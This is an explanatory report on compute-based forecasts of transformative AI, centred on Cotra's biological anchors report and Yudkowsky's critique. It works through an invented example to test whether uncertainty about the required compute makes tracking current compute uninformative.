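# Does uncertainty about the compute needed for transformative AI make tracking compute uninformative?

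## How a compute-based forecast turns computing power into a date

A compute-based forecast of transformative AI compares the amount of computation that developers can put into training a single AI system with the amount they would need to train one that changed the world as much as farming or industry did. The available amount has been growing for years, and the forecast date is the year in which it would pass the required amount if that growth continued. The best-known example is Ajeya Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), a draft report she wrote as an analyst at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that funds work on the risks of AI.

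Analysts can often estimate how much computation went into an existing system to within a small factor, but estimates of how much transformative AI would need span ten or more orders of magnitude. Some critics infer that compute tracking, which means measuring how much computation developers use and projecting its growth, can barely improve the forecast, no matter how careful it is. Whether they are right depends on how the forecast combines the two quantities into a date.

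### The units

A FLOP is one floating-point operation, roughly one addition or multiplication of two numbers. Training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train a model. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, the 2020 paper that introduced OpenAI's language model GPT-3, calculates the model's training compute in an appendix. It multiplies about 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) by 300 billion tokens (fragments of words) of training text and by 6 FLOP per parameter per token, which gives 3.14 × 10^23 FLOP. The calculation leaves out one part of the work, the attention operation, because it typically adds less than 10%.

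FLOP/s looks similar to FLOP but is a rate that describes hardware. A machine running steadily at 10^15 FLOP/s would have needed about ten years to train GPT-3.

Forecasters in this field nearly always count in orders of magnitude (OOMs), or factors of ten, because the quantities are so far apart that arithmetic differences between them mean little. Twelve OOMs are a factor of a trillion. The table of models in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) lists Google's PaLM at 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP of training compute, roughly eight times as much as GPT-3, or 0.9 OOMs more.

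Transformative AI (TAI) is defined by its effect, whatever the system's design. Holden Karnofsky (2016), in *Some background on our views regarding advanced artificial intelligence*, used the term for AI that brings about a transition at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. In Daniel Filan's (2021) interview *Forecasting Transformative AI*, Cotra quantified this as economic growth becoming ten times faster, so that the world economy doubles every two and a half years instead of about every twenty-five.

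The compute requirement is the training compute that would suffice for transformative AI with the algorithms of a stated year, since improved algorithms need less compute. In image recognition, the training compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance fell by a factor of 44 between 2012 and 2019, according to a study that Cotra drew on. In his 2022 summary of her report, *Biological Anchors*, the blogger Scott Alexander uses a requirement of 10^33 FLOP with 2020 algorithms. At the slower rate of improvement that Cotra assumed for transformative AI, the same system would take about 10^32 FLOP with 2030 algorithms.

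A forecaster can account for algorithmic progress by lowering the compute requirement over time or by raising effective compute, but doing both would count the progress twice. Effective compute is physical training compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since a stated year. For example, a run of 10^24 FLOP with algorithms ten times as efficient as those of 2020 counts as 10^25 FLOP of effective compute in 2020 terms.

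### The structure of the 2020 report

Cotra estimated when some developer would be able to afford the computation to train one model that would transform the economy if copied and put to work everywhere, and she used that date as a proxy for the arrival of transformative AI. *Grokking Bioanchors*, a 2022 guide to her report from Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, gives reasons for choosing compute as the variable. Compute has a standard unit, which data and algorithms lack. There is also historical evidence that compute was the limiting factor, because many of the methods behind deep learning had been around for decades and became competitive only when researchers got more computing power.

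The forecast estimates how much compute a transformative model would take with 2020 algorithms, and when someone could first afford that much.

Cotra answered the first with a requirement distribution, a forecaster's probabilities for the possible values of the compute requirement. She built it by blending six hypotheses, most of them tied to a biological anchor (an estimate of the requirement that starts from a biological quantity, such as the computation of a brain or of evolution). She reserved 10% of the probability for the true figure being above all six. She told Filan that the resulting distribution spans about 22 orders of magnitude.

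Cotra also set the probability of any requirement below 10^23 FLOP to roughly zero and reduced the probability of requirements between 10^23 and 10^27 FLOP. DeepMind had already used about 10^23 FLOP, at a cost of around $1 million, to train AlphaStar to play the video game StarCraft. She reasoned that if that much compute were enough for transformative AI, some company would probably have built it already. Her forecast therefore uses present-day compute both as the starting point for growth and as a lower bound on the requirement.

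For the second question, she projected three trends. The price of computation, which was about a dollar per 10^17 FLOP in 2020, would halve every 2.5 years. Spending on the largest training run would reach $1 billion in 2025 and then double every two years, up to 1% of the GDP of the largest national economy. Algorithms would double in efficiency every two to three years. She gave these projections much less attention than the compute requirement, as *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* points out before disputing some of them.

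The table holds the compute requirement fixed at Alexander's 10^33 FLOP to make the trends easier to follow. It also uses his rounded figures for spending and for algorithmic progress (a factor of ten per decade). The remaining figures follow from these by arithmetic.

| | 2020 | 2040 |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on the largest training run | $1 million | $100 billion |
| FLOP per dollar | 10^17 | 2.6 × 10^19 |
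| Affordable training compute | 10^23 FLOP | 2.6 × 10^30 FLOP |
| Requirement with that year's algorithms | 10^33 FLOP | 10^31 FLOP |
| Remaining gap | 10 OOMs | 0.6 OOM |

By 2040 the gap has nearly closed, and at the projected rates it closes completely within another two years. A requirement of 10^33 FLOP therefore gives a date in the early 2040s. If the requirement were 10^30 FLOP, the same trends would meet it around 2033.

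Cotra in effect ran this calculation for every value in the distribution. The probability that a transformative model is affordable by a given year is then the share of the distribution that lies at or below the effective compute of that year:

P(affordable by year Y) = P(requirement ≤ effective compute in year Y)

Here the forecast holds the requirement fixed in 2020 terms and counts all growth as growth in effective compute. The probability it gives for a date is the share of the distribution over possible requirements that effective compute will have reached by then. As effective compute grows, that probability rises faster through the ranges where the distribution is more concentrated.

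According to Alexander's summary, the resulting 2020 forecast gave transformative AI a 10% probability by 2031, 50% by 2052 and just under 80% by 2100. The probability could not have passed 90% within the century, because Cotra assumed that transformative AI would not come before 2100 if the compute requirement lay beyond all six hypotheses. These figures are historical and should not be read as a current estimate, since Alexander judges in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) that a forecast centred on the 2050s no longer seems plausible.

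### The arrival formula

Most of this machinery can go without losing the logic. Suppose that effective compute grows by a fixed number of OOMs each year, and that the requirement is a single number in the same units, with the same base year for algorithms. Then the time until the one reaches the other is a distance divided by a speed:

years to arrival = (log10 requirement − log10 current effective compute) / annual growth in OOMs

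The logarithms turn ratios into distances. The log10 of 10^33 is 33 and the log10 of 10^23 is 23, so the distance between them is 10 orders of magnitude (OOMs).

In Cotra's projections, the gap between required and available compute closes by about 0.4 orders of magnitude (OOM) a year after 2025 (she had spending rise faster before then). The price of compute halves every 2.5 years, which contributes 0.12 OOM a year. Spending doubles every two years, which contributes 0.15, and algorithmic efficiency doubles every two to three years, which contributes 0.10 to 0.15. At that rate, each OOM takes two and a half years to close, so raising the compute requirement by a factor of a thousand delays the forecast date by only seven or eight years.

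The formula estimates when there will be enough compute for transformative AI, but transformative AI itself could come later. Cotra told Filan that developers might have the compute and still lack the data or simulated environments needed for training. Karnofsky's *Forecasting transformative AI* (2021), a summary of her report for lay readers, adds that they might also lack the researchers, the experiments and, perhaps most importantly, a way to set up training so that the system gets an enormous number of tries at the task that matters. If nobody finds a way to do this for original scientific research, for example, extra compute does not help.

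After the developer has paid, training and deployment each add a further delay. Filan pointed out that a computation of 10^30 FLOP would take around 10^5 days, or nearly three centuries, on a machine running at 10^20 FLOP/s. Cotra thought that developers could avoid most of this delay by processing many training examples in parallel, though she was unsure about the very largest runs. Deployment matters because her definition of transformative AI requires the economy to speed up, and a finished model doesn't affect growth until firms have put a great many copies of it to work.

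The affordability date can also be too late. A collection of specialised systems, perhaps with some hand-written code, might transform the economy before anyone could afford the single large model the calculation is based on. Cotra treated the affordability date as a middle estimate partly for this reason.

The fixed growth rate is also a simplification. Spending cannot keep doubling every two years because the size of the economy limits it, and Cotra's model includes this limit. She also expected hardware prices to level off after falling by about six orders of magnitude. Assuming a fixed growth rate therefore works tolerably well over a few years, but over several decades it tends to make the forecast date too early.

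### An invented example

The argument about compute tracking is easier to test with round numbers, so this report uses one simple example throughout. In this example, the compute needed for transformative AI is equally likely to fall anywhere between 10^25 and 10^37 FLOP on a logarithmic scale. Effective compute is 10^25 FLOP today and grows by exactly one order of magnitude (OOM) a year.

These figures are illustrative, not estimates. The growth rate is 1 OOM a year so that each OOM of compute still needed takes one year to reach, and the range is twelve OOMs wide because critics of compute-based forecasts have about that width in mind. The example also excludes requirements above the top of the range, whereas Cotra assigned a 10% probability to a requirement larger than any of her six hypotheses predicted.

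"Equally likely on a logarithmic scale" means that each OOM in the range has the same probability, one in twelve. A requirement between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP is as likely as one between 10^36 and 10^37, although the second interval is a hundred billion times as wide. The range starts at the current level of effective compute because any lower requirement would already have been met. Cotra trimmed her own distribution for the same reason.

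With these assumptions, the formula reduces to subtracting 25 from the requirement's exponent. If the requirement is 10^28 FLOP, arrival is 28 − 25 = 3 years away, and if it is 10^37 FLOP, arrival is twelve years away. Since every OOM in the range is equally likely, arrival is equally likely in each of the next twelve years. The chance of arrival within t years is therefore t/12, or 25% within three years and 75% within nine. The median requirement is 10^31 FLOP, so the median arrival is six years away.

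Compute tracking supplies the second term of the formula, current effective compute. The physical part of that term can be estimated quite reliably, since anyone can redo the GPT-3 calculation from three published numbers. No comparable calculation exists for the first term, the compute needed for transformative AI, which in the example could be a million times higher or lower than its middle value. How much does a better estimate of the second term help when the first is so uncertain?

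## Why estimates of the required compute differ so widely

Nobody has trained a transformative model, so forecasters can't count the operations a finished training run used. They have to start from another process that produced intelligence and adjust for how training a machine differs from it. Cotra took her starting points from biology. The smallest is the computation one human brain performs while growing up, and the largest is the computation performed by every nervous system in the history of animal life. The two differ by a factor of about 10^17 before any adjustment.

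### The six anchors

In the table, a subjective second is as much experience as a person has in one second. The horizon is how long a model must act during training before it is possible to tell whether a slightly different model would have done better. All the medians assume 2020 algorithms.

| Hypothesis | Quantity taken from biology | Calculation | Median requirement | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
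| Lifetime | Computation of one brain from birth to age 32 | 10^15 FLOP/s × 10^9 seconds = 10^24 FLOP, then multiplied by about 1,000 | 10^27 FLOP (10^28 after Cotra cut off low values) | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | Speed of the human brain | 10^16 FLOP per subjective second × a horizon of about 32 seconds × the number of horizons needed | 10^31 FLOP | 20% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | Speed of the human brain | The same, with a horizon of about 9 hours | 3 × 10^34 FLOP | 30% |
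| Neural network, long horizon | Speed of the human brain | The same, with a horizon of about a year | 10^38 FLOP | 15% |
| Genome | Speed of the brain and size of the genome | The same formula, with 7.5 × 10^8 parameters and a horizon of about 5 years | 3 × 10^33 FLOP | 10% |
| Evolution | Computation of all nervous systems since the first neurons | 10^16 seconds × 10^25 FLOP/s | 10^41 FLOP | 10% |
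| None of the six | None | None | Above all six | 10% |

The lifetime anchor is the simplest, and Cotra trusted it least. Her factor of 1,000 accounts for machines needing more experience than people do. A person would need about 100 lifetimes to read GPT-3's training text, and AlphaStar played the equivalent of 10,000 lifetimes of StarCraft. She called the exact factor somewhat arbitrary.

For the three neural-network hypotheses, she assumed a model that does about ten times as much computation per second as the brain and has around 3 × 10^14 parameters, slightly fewer than the brain has synapses. The number of horizons it must train on grows with the number of parameters, at a rate she estimated from existing models. The three hypotheses differ only in horizon length, which she called her biggest source of uncertainty. She considered anything from one subjective second to several years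 plausible.

Her case for a long horizon is that a transformative model would probably have to learn new skills as efficiently as a person, and natural selection shaped that ability over generations lasting months or years. But developers may be able to shorten the horizon by rewarding a model for behaviour they expect to help later, or by splitting a long task into short steps of reasoning. OpenAI's system for the video game Dota learned to play well with a horizon of about two minutes, although a game lasts around twenty.

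Her report illustrates how much depends on this by supposing that a fixed fraction of the training data goes to the shortest skills, the same fraction of what remains goes to skills ten times as long, and so on. Nobody knows the right fraction, but lowering it from 80% to 20% raises the average horizon from 15 minutes to 4.4 years, which raises the compute requirement by about five orders of magnitude.

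The genome anchor also assumes a horizon of years, but its median is 4.5 orders of magnitude below that of the long-horizon hypothesis because it assumes so few parameters. Evolution searched over compact genomes, and perhaps researchers could do something similar. Cotra doubted it, because the genome anchor implies that in 2020 it would have cost only about $2 million to train a model that learned an unfamiliar video game as quickly as a person, and nobody had managed it despite various attempts. The neural-network formula gives about $200 million for the same model, which would explain why it didn't exist.

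The weights are judgements too. Cotra thought it about 80% likely that the compute implied by the long-horizon hypothesis, or less, would be enough, but could see how someone else might put the probability at a third. That person would put most of the probability on the evolution anchor or on even higher requirements.

### The evolution anchor, worked through

The evolution anchor multiplies the time for which nervous systems have existed by the computation they performed each second. Animals with neurons go back about 600 million years, or roughly 10^16 seconds. For the second factor, Cotra used nematodes, a group of tiny worms. She assumed a typical population of 10^21 animals, each performing about 10^4 FLOP/s:

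10^16 seconds × 10^21 animals × 10^4 FLOP/s per animal = 10^41 FLOP

Large brains hardly change the total. Seven billion people at 10^15 FLOP/s each together perform about 7 × 10^24 FLOP/s, slightly less than the nematodes do, and for most of evolutionary history there were far fewer people or none.

Cotra thought researchers could probably use less computation than this figure, with smaller populations and cleaner tests of fitness, because natural selection was never under pressure to economise on computation. At the rate above, AlphaStar's whole training run corresponds to less than one second of early evolution, when the only animals with neurons were probably tiny jellyfish-like creatures. She still left the median at 10^41 FLOP, partly to make up for things she might have missed, such as the precursors of neurons.

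Nuño Sempere, in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*, argues that Cotra left out the compute needed to simulate the environment. Neurons respond to their surroundings, so rerunning evolution would require simulating those surroundings as well as the brains. He doesn't know how detailed the simulated environment would have to be. His low-end example is a world like that of the video game Minecraft, which needs about 5 × 10^11 FLOP/s, and his high-end example is an Earth-sized planet with a complex atmosphere. The error could therefore be negligible or many orders of magnitude.

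Sempere's own examples suggest that simulating a coarse environment would add very little compute. One is a supercomputer for weather and climate work that runs at 60 petaFLOP/s, or 6 × 10^16 FLOP/s. It would take more than a hundred million of them to match the 10^25 FLOP/s that Cotra assigned to neurons. His objection matters if intelligence could evolve only in a world simulated in much finer detail than today's weather, which remains possible. He expected it to change most people's forecasts only slightly, because the anchor has a weight of 10%.

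Ahuja and Schmidt's *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* bounds the evolution anchor by calculating how much computation could have been powered by all the energy Earth has received from the Sun. An earlier version of this calculation used Landauer's principle, which sets the theoretical minimum energy for computation. The paper instead uses the energy efficiency of the human brain, which gives an upper bound of 6 × 10^40 FLOP, and that of the whole human body, which gives 2 × 10^40 FLOP. Both bounds are four to six orders of magnitude below the Landauer figure.

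The lower of the two figures is a fifth of Cotra's estimate, or 0.7 orders of magnitude less. That is close agreement for a draft built on entirely different inputs. The draft doesn't answer Sempere's objection, though, because it puts an upper bound on what organisms could have computed and leaves out the compute needed to simulate the world around them.

### Where the width comes from

Differences between the anchors account for much of the spread. Their medians span 13 orders of magnitude, from 10^28 to 10^41 FLOP, and the choice of horizon alone moves the neural-network median by seven orders of magnitude. If we treat each anchor's median as exact, to isolate the differences between anchors, and exclude the 10% chance that none applies, Cotra's weights give a standard deviation (roughly, the typical distance from the average) of about 3.5 orders of magnitude.

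Each anchor is also uncertain on its own. For the lifetime and evolution anchors, Cotra multiplied the biological quantity by an adjustment factor with a standard deviation of about 5 OOMs. In the neural-network hypotheses, raising the estimate of the model's speed by one OOM raises the compute requirement by about two, because a faster model tends to have more parameters and so needs more data.

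The variances of these two kinds of uncertainty add. If we assume, for illustration, that every anchor has a standard deviation of 4 OOMs around its own median, the total standard deviation is √(3.5² + 4²), or about 5.3 OOMs. Learning which anchor is right would then reduce it only to 4 OOMs.

The remaining 10% is the chance that the requirement lies above anything the anchors predict. Cotra thought that 25% would be defensible but couldn't see how anyone would defend 50% or more. Critics dispute whether a brain's computation is evidence of how much compute a training run needs, and a forecaster who shares their doubts has reason to assign less probability to the anchors without knowing where else to put it. Cotra didn't know either, so she drew a dummy distribution for this case to make her chart add up. Its position doesn't affect her forecast.

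Existing systems narrow the distribution slightly by making the lowest compute requirements less likely. When Cotra excluded requirements that AI companies would probably have met already, the lifetime anchor lost about 30% of its probability, the short-horizon hypothesis lost about 10%, and the others lost less than 5% each.

### Three ways to measure the width

Forecasters describe the width of their distributions in different ways, and the numbers aren't interchangeable. A full range covers every value with any probability, so a small probability far out in the tail can add several orders of magnitude to it. A central 90% interval leaves out the lowest and highest 5%. A standard deviation is much smaller than either.

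The table applies these measures to two distributions. One is the running example, in which the requirement is equally likely to fall anywhere between 10^25 and 10^37 FLOP. The other is a bell curve on the logarithmic scale with a standard deviation of 3 orders of magnitude.

| Measure of width | Running example | Bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| Full range | 12 OOMs | No limit |
| Central 90% interval | 10.8 OOMs | 9.9 OOMs |
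| Central 50% interval | 6 OOMs | 4 OOMs |
| Standard deviation | 3.5 OOMs | 3 OOMs |

For these two distributions, "twelve orders of magnitude" and "a standard deviation of three" describe nearly the same uncertainty, although they sound very different.

Critics of Cotra's forecast often have in mind the full width of her distribution. *Scaling transformative autoregressive models* (Barnett and Besiroglu, 2023) puts it at over 20 orders of magnitude (OOMs), in line with her own figure of about 22. Both figures include the distribution's thin tails, but more than half of her probability is on the genome, medium-horizon and long-horizon hypotheses, whose medians lie within 4.5 OOMs of one another.

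A central 90% interval for her whole distribution has no definite upper end, because the 95th percentile falls somewhere in the 10% of the probability that she left unplaced.

### Later estimates

Matthew Barnett's *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future of AI*, published by Epoch AI in May 2023, gives a distribution centred near 10^32 FLOP with 2023 algorithms and a standard deviation of about 3 orders of magnitude. If the distribution is roughly a bell curve on a log scale, its central 90% interval runs from about 10^27 to 10^37 FLOP. That interval spans about 10 orders of magnitude, or about half of "over 20 orders of magnitude". Comparing only the standard deviation with that range would make Barnett's distribution look about a seventh as wide.

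Barnett gave a reason to doubt the highest estimates. Extrapolating from the performance of language models, he argued that less than about 10^35 FLOP would probably be enough to train a model whose writing people could hardly tell from a human's over the length of a scientific paper. He treated this as a soft upper bound on the compute needed to match human performance across a wide range of tasks. It is six orders of magnitude below the evolution anchor.

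Extrapolating from scaling laws instead of biology doesn't by itself make the compute requirement much less uncertain. The result depends on how much text a judge would have to read before telling the model's writing from an expert's. Barnett and Besiroglu polled their colleagues on how long that text would have to be for a transformative model, and put the 15th percentile at 3,129 tokens and the 85th at 141,714, a factor of about 45. With the scaling law they used, making the text ten times longer takes about 6.5 orders of magnitude more compute, so a factor of 45 in length becomes nearly 11 orders of magnitude in compute.

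Some of the later narrowing came from a modelling choice. To turn the upper bound into a central estimate, Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model* multiplied every requirement's distance from 10^25 FLOP, in orders of magnitude, by 5/7. A requirement of 10^39 FLOP became 10^35. The adjustment makes sense if the method overstates the compute needed, but it also narrows the range of estimates by two-sevenths, and the researchers chose the fraction by judgement.

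Estimates also differ because they are of different quantities. Cotra estimated the compute needed to train one model that could transform the economy. Barnett estimated the size of the largest training run in the year before transformative AI, and one of his criteria for transformative AI is that world output grows by 30% in a year. His base year is also three years later, but at the rate of algorithmic progress Cotra assumed, that lowers the requirement by less than half an order of magnitude.

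*GATE* (2025), an economic model of automation, uses a stricter target, the effective compute needed to automate essentially all tasks in the economy. Its default is 10^36.5 FLOP, within a range of 10^33 to 10^41. This is narrower than Cotra's full spread, but the figures come from her report and so add no new evidence about the requirement. The range runs from near the median of her genome anchor to the median of her evolution anchor, which excludes most of the values under her lifetime and short-horizon hypotheses. The model also has a separate, adjustable gap between the compute at which automation starts to spread and the compute at which it is complete. A forecaster who counts the early stage of automation as transformative will give a lower requirement than one who counts only full automation.

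Other forecasters have borrowed Cotra's distribution too. According to *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, participants in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament forecast hardware prices, spending and algorithms, and their forecasts differed substantially from hers. They didn't forecast the compute requirement, and the analysts took her distribution as given. In 2026, Alexander wrote in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* that her anchors fit both the progress since 2020 and his sense of how far AI still has to go. His impression favours her placement of the anchors, but it can't show how wide the distribution should be.

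### Is it really ten orders of magnitude?

The premise holds for Cotra's distribution even if we again assume that each anchor is exactly right about its own median. Her 10th percentile would then be the short-horizon median, 10^31 FLOP, and the highest anchor would be at 10^41 FLOP, with the last 10% of her probability above it. The middle 80% would still span ten orders of magnitude, and the uncertainty within each anchor adds to that.

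Whether Barnett's distribution spans ten orders of magnitude (OOMs) depends on the interval used. The central 80% covers fewer than eight OOMs, the central 90% just under ten, and the central 95% nearly twelve. The range in *GATE* is below ten OOMs on any reading. The claim that the requirement is uncertain by "ten or more orders of magnitude" therefore applies either to Cotra's distribution or to a narrower one with most of its tails included.

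The critics' argument doesn't depend on the number ten, though. Even the middle half of Barnett's distribution spans four orders of magnitude, a factor of about ten thousand, which is far more than the uncertainty about current compute.

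## The argument that an unknown requirement makes compute data uninformative

The best-known criticism of forecasts of this kind is Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), an essay written as imaginary conversations with forecasters from 1988 to 2020. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on AI risk. In his view, forecasters can't predict when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive if they don't know how much compute it needs. AGI here means AI that can do roughly whatever a human mind can. Yudkowsky doesn't make the argument about orders of magnitude, which starts from the same ignorance but reaches a weaker conclusion by different steps.

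### Yudkowsky's three factors

According to Yudkowsky, when AGI arrives depends on how much computing power exists, how much people know about cognition and algorithms, and how much computing power it takes to build AGI at each level of knowledge. Computing power grows steadily enough to plot on a graph. Knowledge also grows, but nobody has a good way to measure it. Yudkowsky says "we know almost nothing" about how much computing power a given level of knowledge requires. He thinks ignorance of any one of these three is enough to ruin a forecast of when AGI will arrive.

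He illustrates this with a joke law that the minimum IQ needed to destroy the Earth falls by one point every 18 months. Even if we were certain the law was true, we would know only that the danger was growing. We couldn't work out when it would become acute, because nobody knows what the minimum is today.

Suppose someone guesses that the minimum IQ is 200 and that the smartest living people have an IQ of 190. Under the law, that ten-point gap closes in fifteen years. If the true minimum is 230, the world has sixty years. Yudkowsky calls the figure of 200 garbage and says that adding alternative estimates of the required IQ or of people's current IQs can't repair the model. He comes no closer than this to asking whether better data on current IQs would help.

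He also argues that we can't get the missing number from biology. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict that AGI would arrive in the year engineers could supply a computer with 20 watts. That prediction seems absurd because we know how differently brains and chips use energy. He expects brains and AI programs to use computation just as differently, and thinks comparing their computation seems reasonable only because we know so little about either.

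Cotra allowed for growing knowledge by assuming that better algorithms halve the compute requirement every two to three years. Yudkowsky objected that this rate seems to imply that researchers using 2006 methods could have matched any deep-learning result of 2021 with about fifty times as much compute. In 2006 deep networks mostly didn't work, so extra compute would have helped very little.

Cotra answered in the comments that her definition gives a large, well-funded team a few years to develop its approach, so the team isn't limited to published methods. She thought such a team could have matched the GPT models a couple of years earlier with somewhat more compute, and the Go program AlphaGo several years earlier with significantly more, though she wasn't sure how much more in either case. Her definition avoids the absurd result but makes the requirement harder to check, since nobody ran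 those projects.

In another reply, Carl Shulman, who also studies AI forecasting, argued that compute deserves the most attention because it has grown by many orders of magnitude, while the human labour that goes into AI has grown by only a few. That is a good reason to graph compute first, but it doesn't establish how much compute transformative AI would require.

Yudkowsky accepts that hardware matters. He expects available hardware to grow and the hardware required for AGI to fall until the two meet, and he takes this as good evidence that AGI will come eventually. But he denies that anyone can say when, and he advises planning for no more than two years of warning. Karnofsky objected in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* (2021) that most of Yudkowsky's critique targeted assumptions about how transformative AI will be developed that Cotra's report explicitly doesn't make. Her forecast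 does need a distribution over the compute requirement, though, and Yudkowsky rejects any such distribution built on biology. In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* (2025), he still held that the timelines of Cotra's employer rested on invalid reasoning.

### Moravec's forecast

His main historical example is the roboticist Hans Moravec. In the 1980s Moravec estimated that a computer would need about 10^9 operations per second to detect edges and motion as the retina does. He scaled this up by the number of neurons and got 10^13 operations per second for the whole brain. In *Mind Children* (1988), Moravec projected that a $10 million supercomputer would reach that speed before 2010.

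The hardware forecast was right, if anything a little cautious. By the early 2000s, several supercomputers had passed 10^13 operations per second (Moravec 2004, *Robot Predictions Evolution*), but none of them ran a human-level AI. Virginia Tech built one of these machines in 2004 from 1,100 Macintosh computers for about $6 million.

Moravec's date for AI is less clear-cut than the essay suggests. Yudkowsky's imaginary Moravec predicts strong AI around 2010, and commenters objected that this misreads *Mind Children*. In *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Preface*, Moravec (1998) says *Mind Children* predicted that $10,000 personal computers would reach humanlike performance in forty years, or about 2028. The 2010 date was for supercomputer hardware, and he says those supercomputers weren't available for robotics.

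Even so, the case supports Yudkowsky's point about the requirement. Moravec had estimated how fast a computer must run to do a brain's work. Deep learning systems must first be trained, which takes a huge amount of computation. A machine running at 10^13 operations per second would have taken about a thousand years to train GPT-3. In 1988 researchers could train neural networks only about three layers deep, and programmers wrote most AI programs by hand, so Moravec had no way of knowing that training would become the main computing requirement. Wider error bars around 10^13 operations per second wouldn't have helped much, because he was estimating the wrong quantity.

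In his one good reply, the imaginary Moravec says that computing power was growing so fast that even a thousandfold error in the requirement would move the date by only about ten years. In Cotra's projections, the same error would move the date by seven or eight years. To make a forecast useless, an error has to be much larger than that or be a mistake about what to estimate.

Moravec's actual dates moved mainly because he stopped expecting anyone to pay for a crash program, so his forecasts came to depend on cheap machines. In 1978 he thought a crash program costing billions of dollars might succeed in ten years. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998) he expected the necessary hardware in cheap machines in the 2020s, while his preface from the same year put humanlike competence in $1,000 computers forty years away. His estimate of the requirement rose by only two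 orders of magnitude, from 10^12 operations per second in the 1970s to 10^13 in the 1980s and 10^14 in the 1990s.

"Current compute" can mean different things. In 2004 the Virginia Tech machine performed 10^13 operations per second, while the self-navigating vehicles that Seegrid was building ran on about 10^9. A forecaster has to decide which computer to count before they can know the present level to within a small factor. Cotra uses the largest training run that a developer would pay for.

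### The argument about orders of magnitude

*A comment on Ajeya Cotra’s draft report on AI timelines* comes closest to making the statistical version of the argument. Its author had thought before 2020 that AI was very roughly 10 to 100 years away, and saw little reason to change that view based on a compute requirement spread over more than 20 orders of magnitude. But the main complaint was that Cotra used single numbers for hardware prices, algorithmic progress and spending, which made her final forecast look more certain than it should. If anything, this complaint is a reason to study compute trends more.

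*Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute* also treats the compute requirement as the main disagreement. It asks what AI developers would have built by 2021 if computers had suddenly become a trillion times faster in 2016, letting them use 10^35 FLOP where they actually used 10^23. The author knows of nothing that matters more to the post's forecast than the answer. Neither work concludes that tracking compute is useless.

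The argument is worth setting out anyway, because it needs no view about brains or biology:

1. The forecast date depends on the gap between the compute requirement and current effective compute.
2. The requirement is uncertain by many orders of magnitude.
3. Current compute is uncertain by far less.
4. The two errors are independent, so a mistake about one tells us nothing about the other.
5. Therefore, removing the error in current compute barely narrows the forecast.

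We can test the last step on the running example. The standard deviation of a flat distribution is its width divided by √12. The example's requirement has a flat distribution 12 OOMs wide, so its standard deviation is 12/√12 = 3.46 OOMs, and its variance, the square of that, is 12.

Suppose the estimate of current compute has a standard deviation of 0.3 OOM, or a factor of two. Its variance is 0.3² = 0.09. Since the variances of independent errors add, the gap has a variance of 12 + 0.09 = 12.09 and a standard deviation of √12.09 = 3.48 OOMs. If compute grows by one OOM a year, the date has a standard deviation of 3.48 years.

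| Error in current compute (standard deviation) | As a factor | Standard deviation of the date | Share of variance due to current compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Exact | 3.46 years | 0% |
| 0.3 OOM | 2 | 3.48 years | 0.7% |
| 1 OOM | 10 | 3.61 years | 7.7% |
| 3 OOMs | 1,000 | 4.58 years | 43% |

Replacing a factor-of-two estimate of current compute with a perfect one reduces the standard deviation of the date by about five days. The effect is small because the errors are squared before they are added. The requirement's standard deviation is about twelve times that of current compute, so its variance is more than 130 times as large.

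The result doesn't depend much on the shape of the distribution. With a standard deviation of 3 OOMs for the requirement, as in Barnett's estimate, the factor-of-two error still accounts for only 1% of the variance. For the error to account for a tenth, the standard deviation of the requirement would have to fall to about 0.9 OOM.

A rough measurement of current compute improves the forecast much more than refining that measurement does, though. If a forecaster knew current compute only to within a factor of a thousand, the forecast would have a standard deviation of 4.58 years. Narrowing the estimate to within a factor of two would reduce this by 1.1 years, about 85 times the further reduction from learning the exact figure.

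The independence premise isn't quite true. Forecasters rule out requirements below the compute developers have already used, so a new figure for current compute also changes the requirement distribution. Suppose current effective compute turns out to be 10^25.3 FLOP, twice the original estimate. If the requirement distribution stayed the same, the median arrival would move from 6 years away to 5.7. But we also know that 10^25.3 FLOP wasn't enough, which raises the median requirement slightly and puts the median arrival 5.85 years away. The forecast changes by half as much, so in this case dropping the premise makes a more precise estimate of current compute even less useful.

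Some errors cancel completely. If a forecaster extrapolates the requirement from the training compute of existing models and underestimates all of that compute by a factor of two, the estimated requirement is also too low by a factor of two, so the ratio between them stays the same. The calculation leaves out the possibility that compute data could reduce uncertainty about the requirement itself, for instance by showing how capabilities have grown with compute, which would make the data more informative.

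### What the argument can support

The premises support the claim that measuring current compute more precisely adds little. An analyst who already knows the size of the largest training run to within a factor of two shouldn't expect a more careful count to change the forecast date much.

To argue that compute tracking as a whole adds little, a critic would also have to show that forecasters would know both the rough level of compute and its growth rate without tracking. Someone has to produce the rough estimate that makes further precision unnecessary, and in the running example that estimate goes out of date quickly. Compute grows a thousandfold in three years, so a forecaster who has only a three-year-old figure and no idea of the growth since then is back near the bottom row of the table. Tracking also measures the growth rate, which the calculation fixes at exactly one order of magnitude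 a year.

Compute-based forecasts can still be informative even if the variance calculation is right. The calculation assumes the requirement distribution is correct, since the distribution's standard deviation would otherwise be meaningless. The running example still gives a 25% chance of arrival within three years and a 75% chance within nine, which is informative to anyone who starts with no idea of the date.

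A critic who calls the forecasts worthless has to reject the distribution itself. *A review of the Bio Anchors report* suggests one way to do so. It questions whether the architectures of 2022 would scale to AGI, and points out that nobody knows how to specify an efficiently searchable set of algorithms that includes one that would. Without such a set, even enough compute to rerun evolution might not produce AGI. Yudkowsky similarly suspected in 2021 that a model with GPT's architecture, scaled up to the size of a brain and trained with the methods of the day, would mostly level off not far beyond GPT-3.

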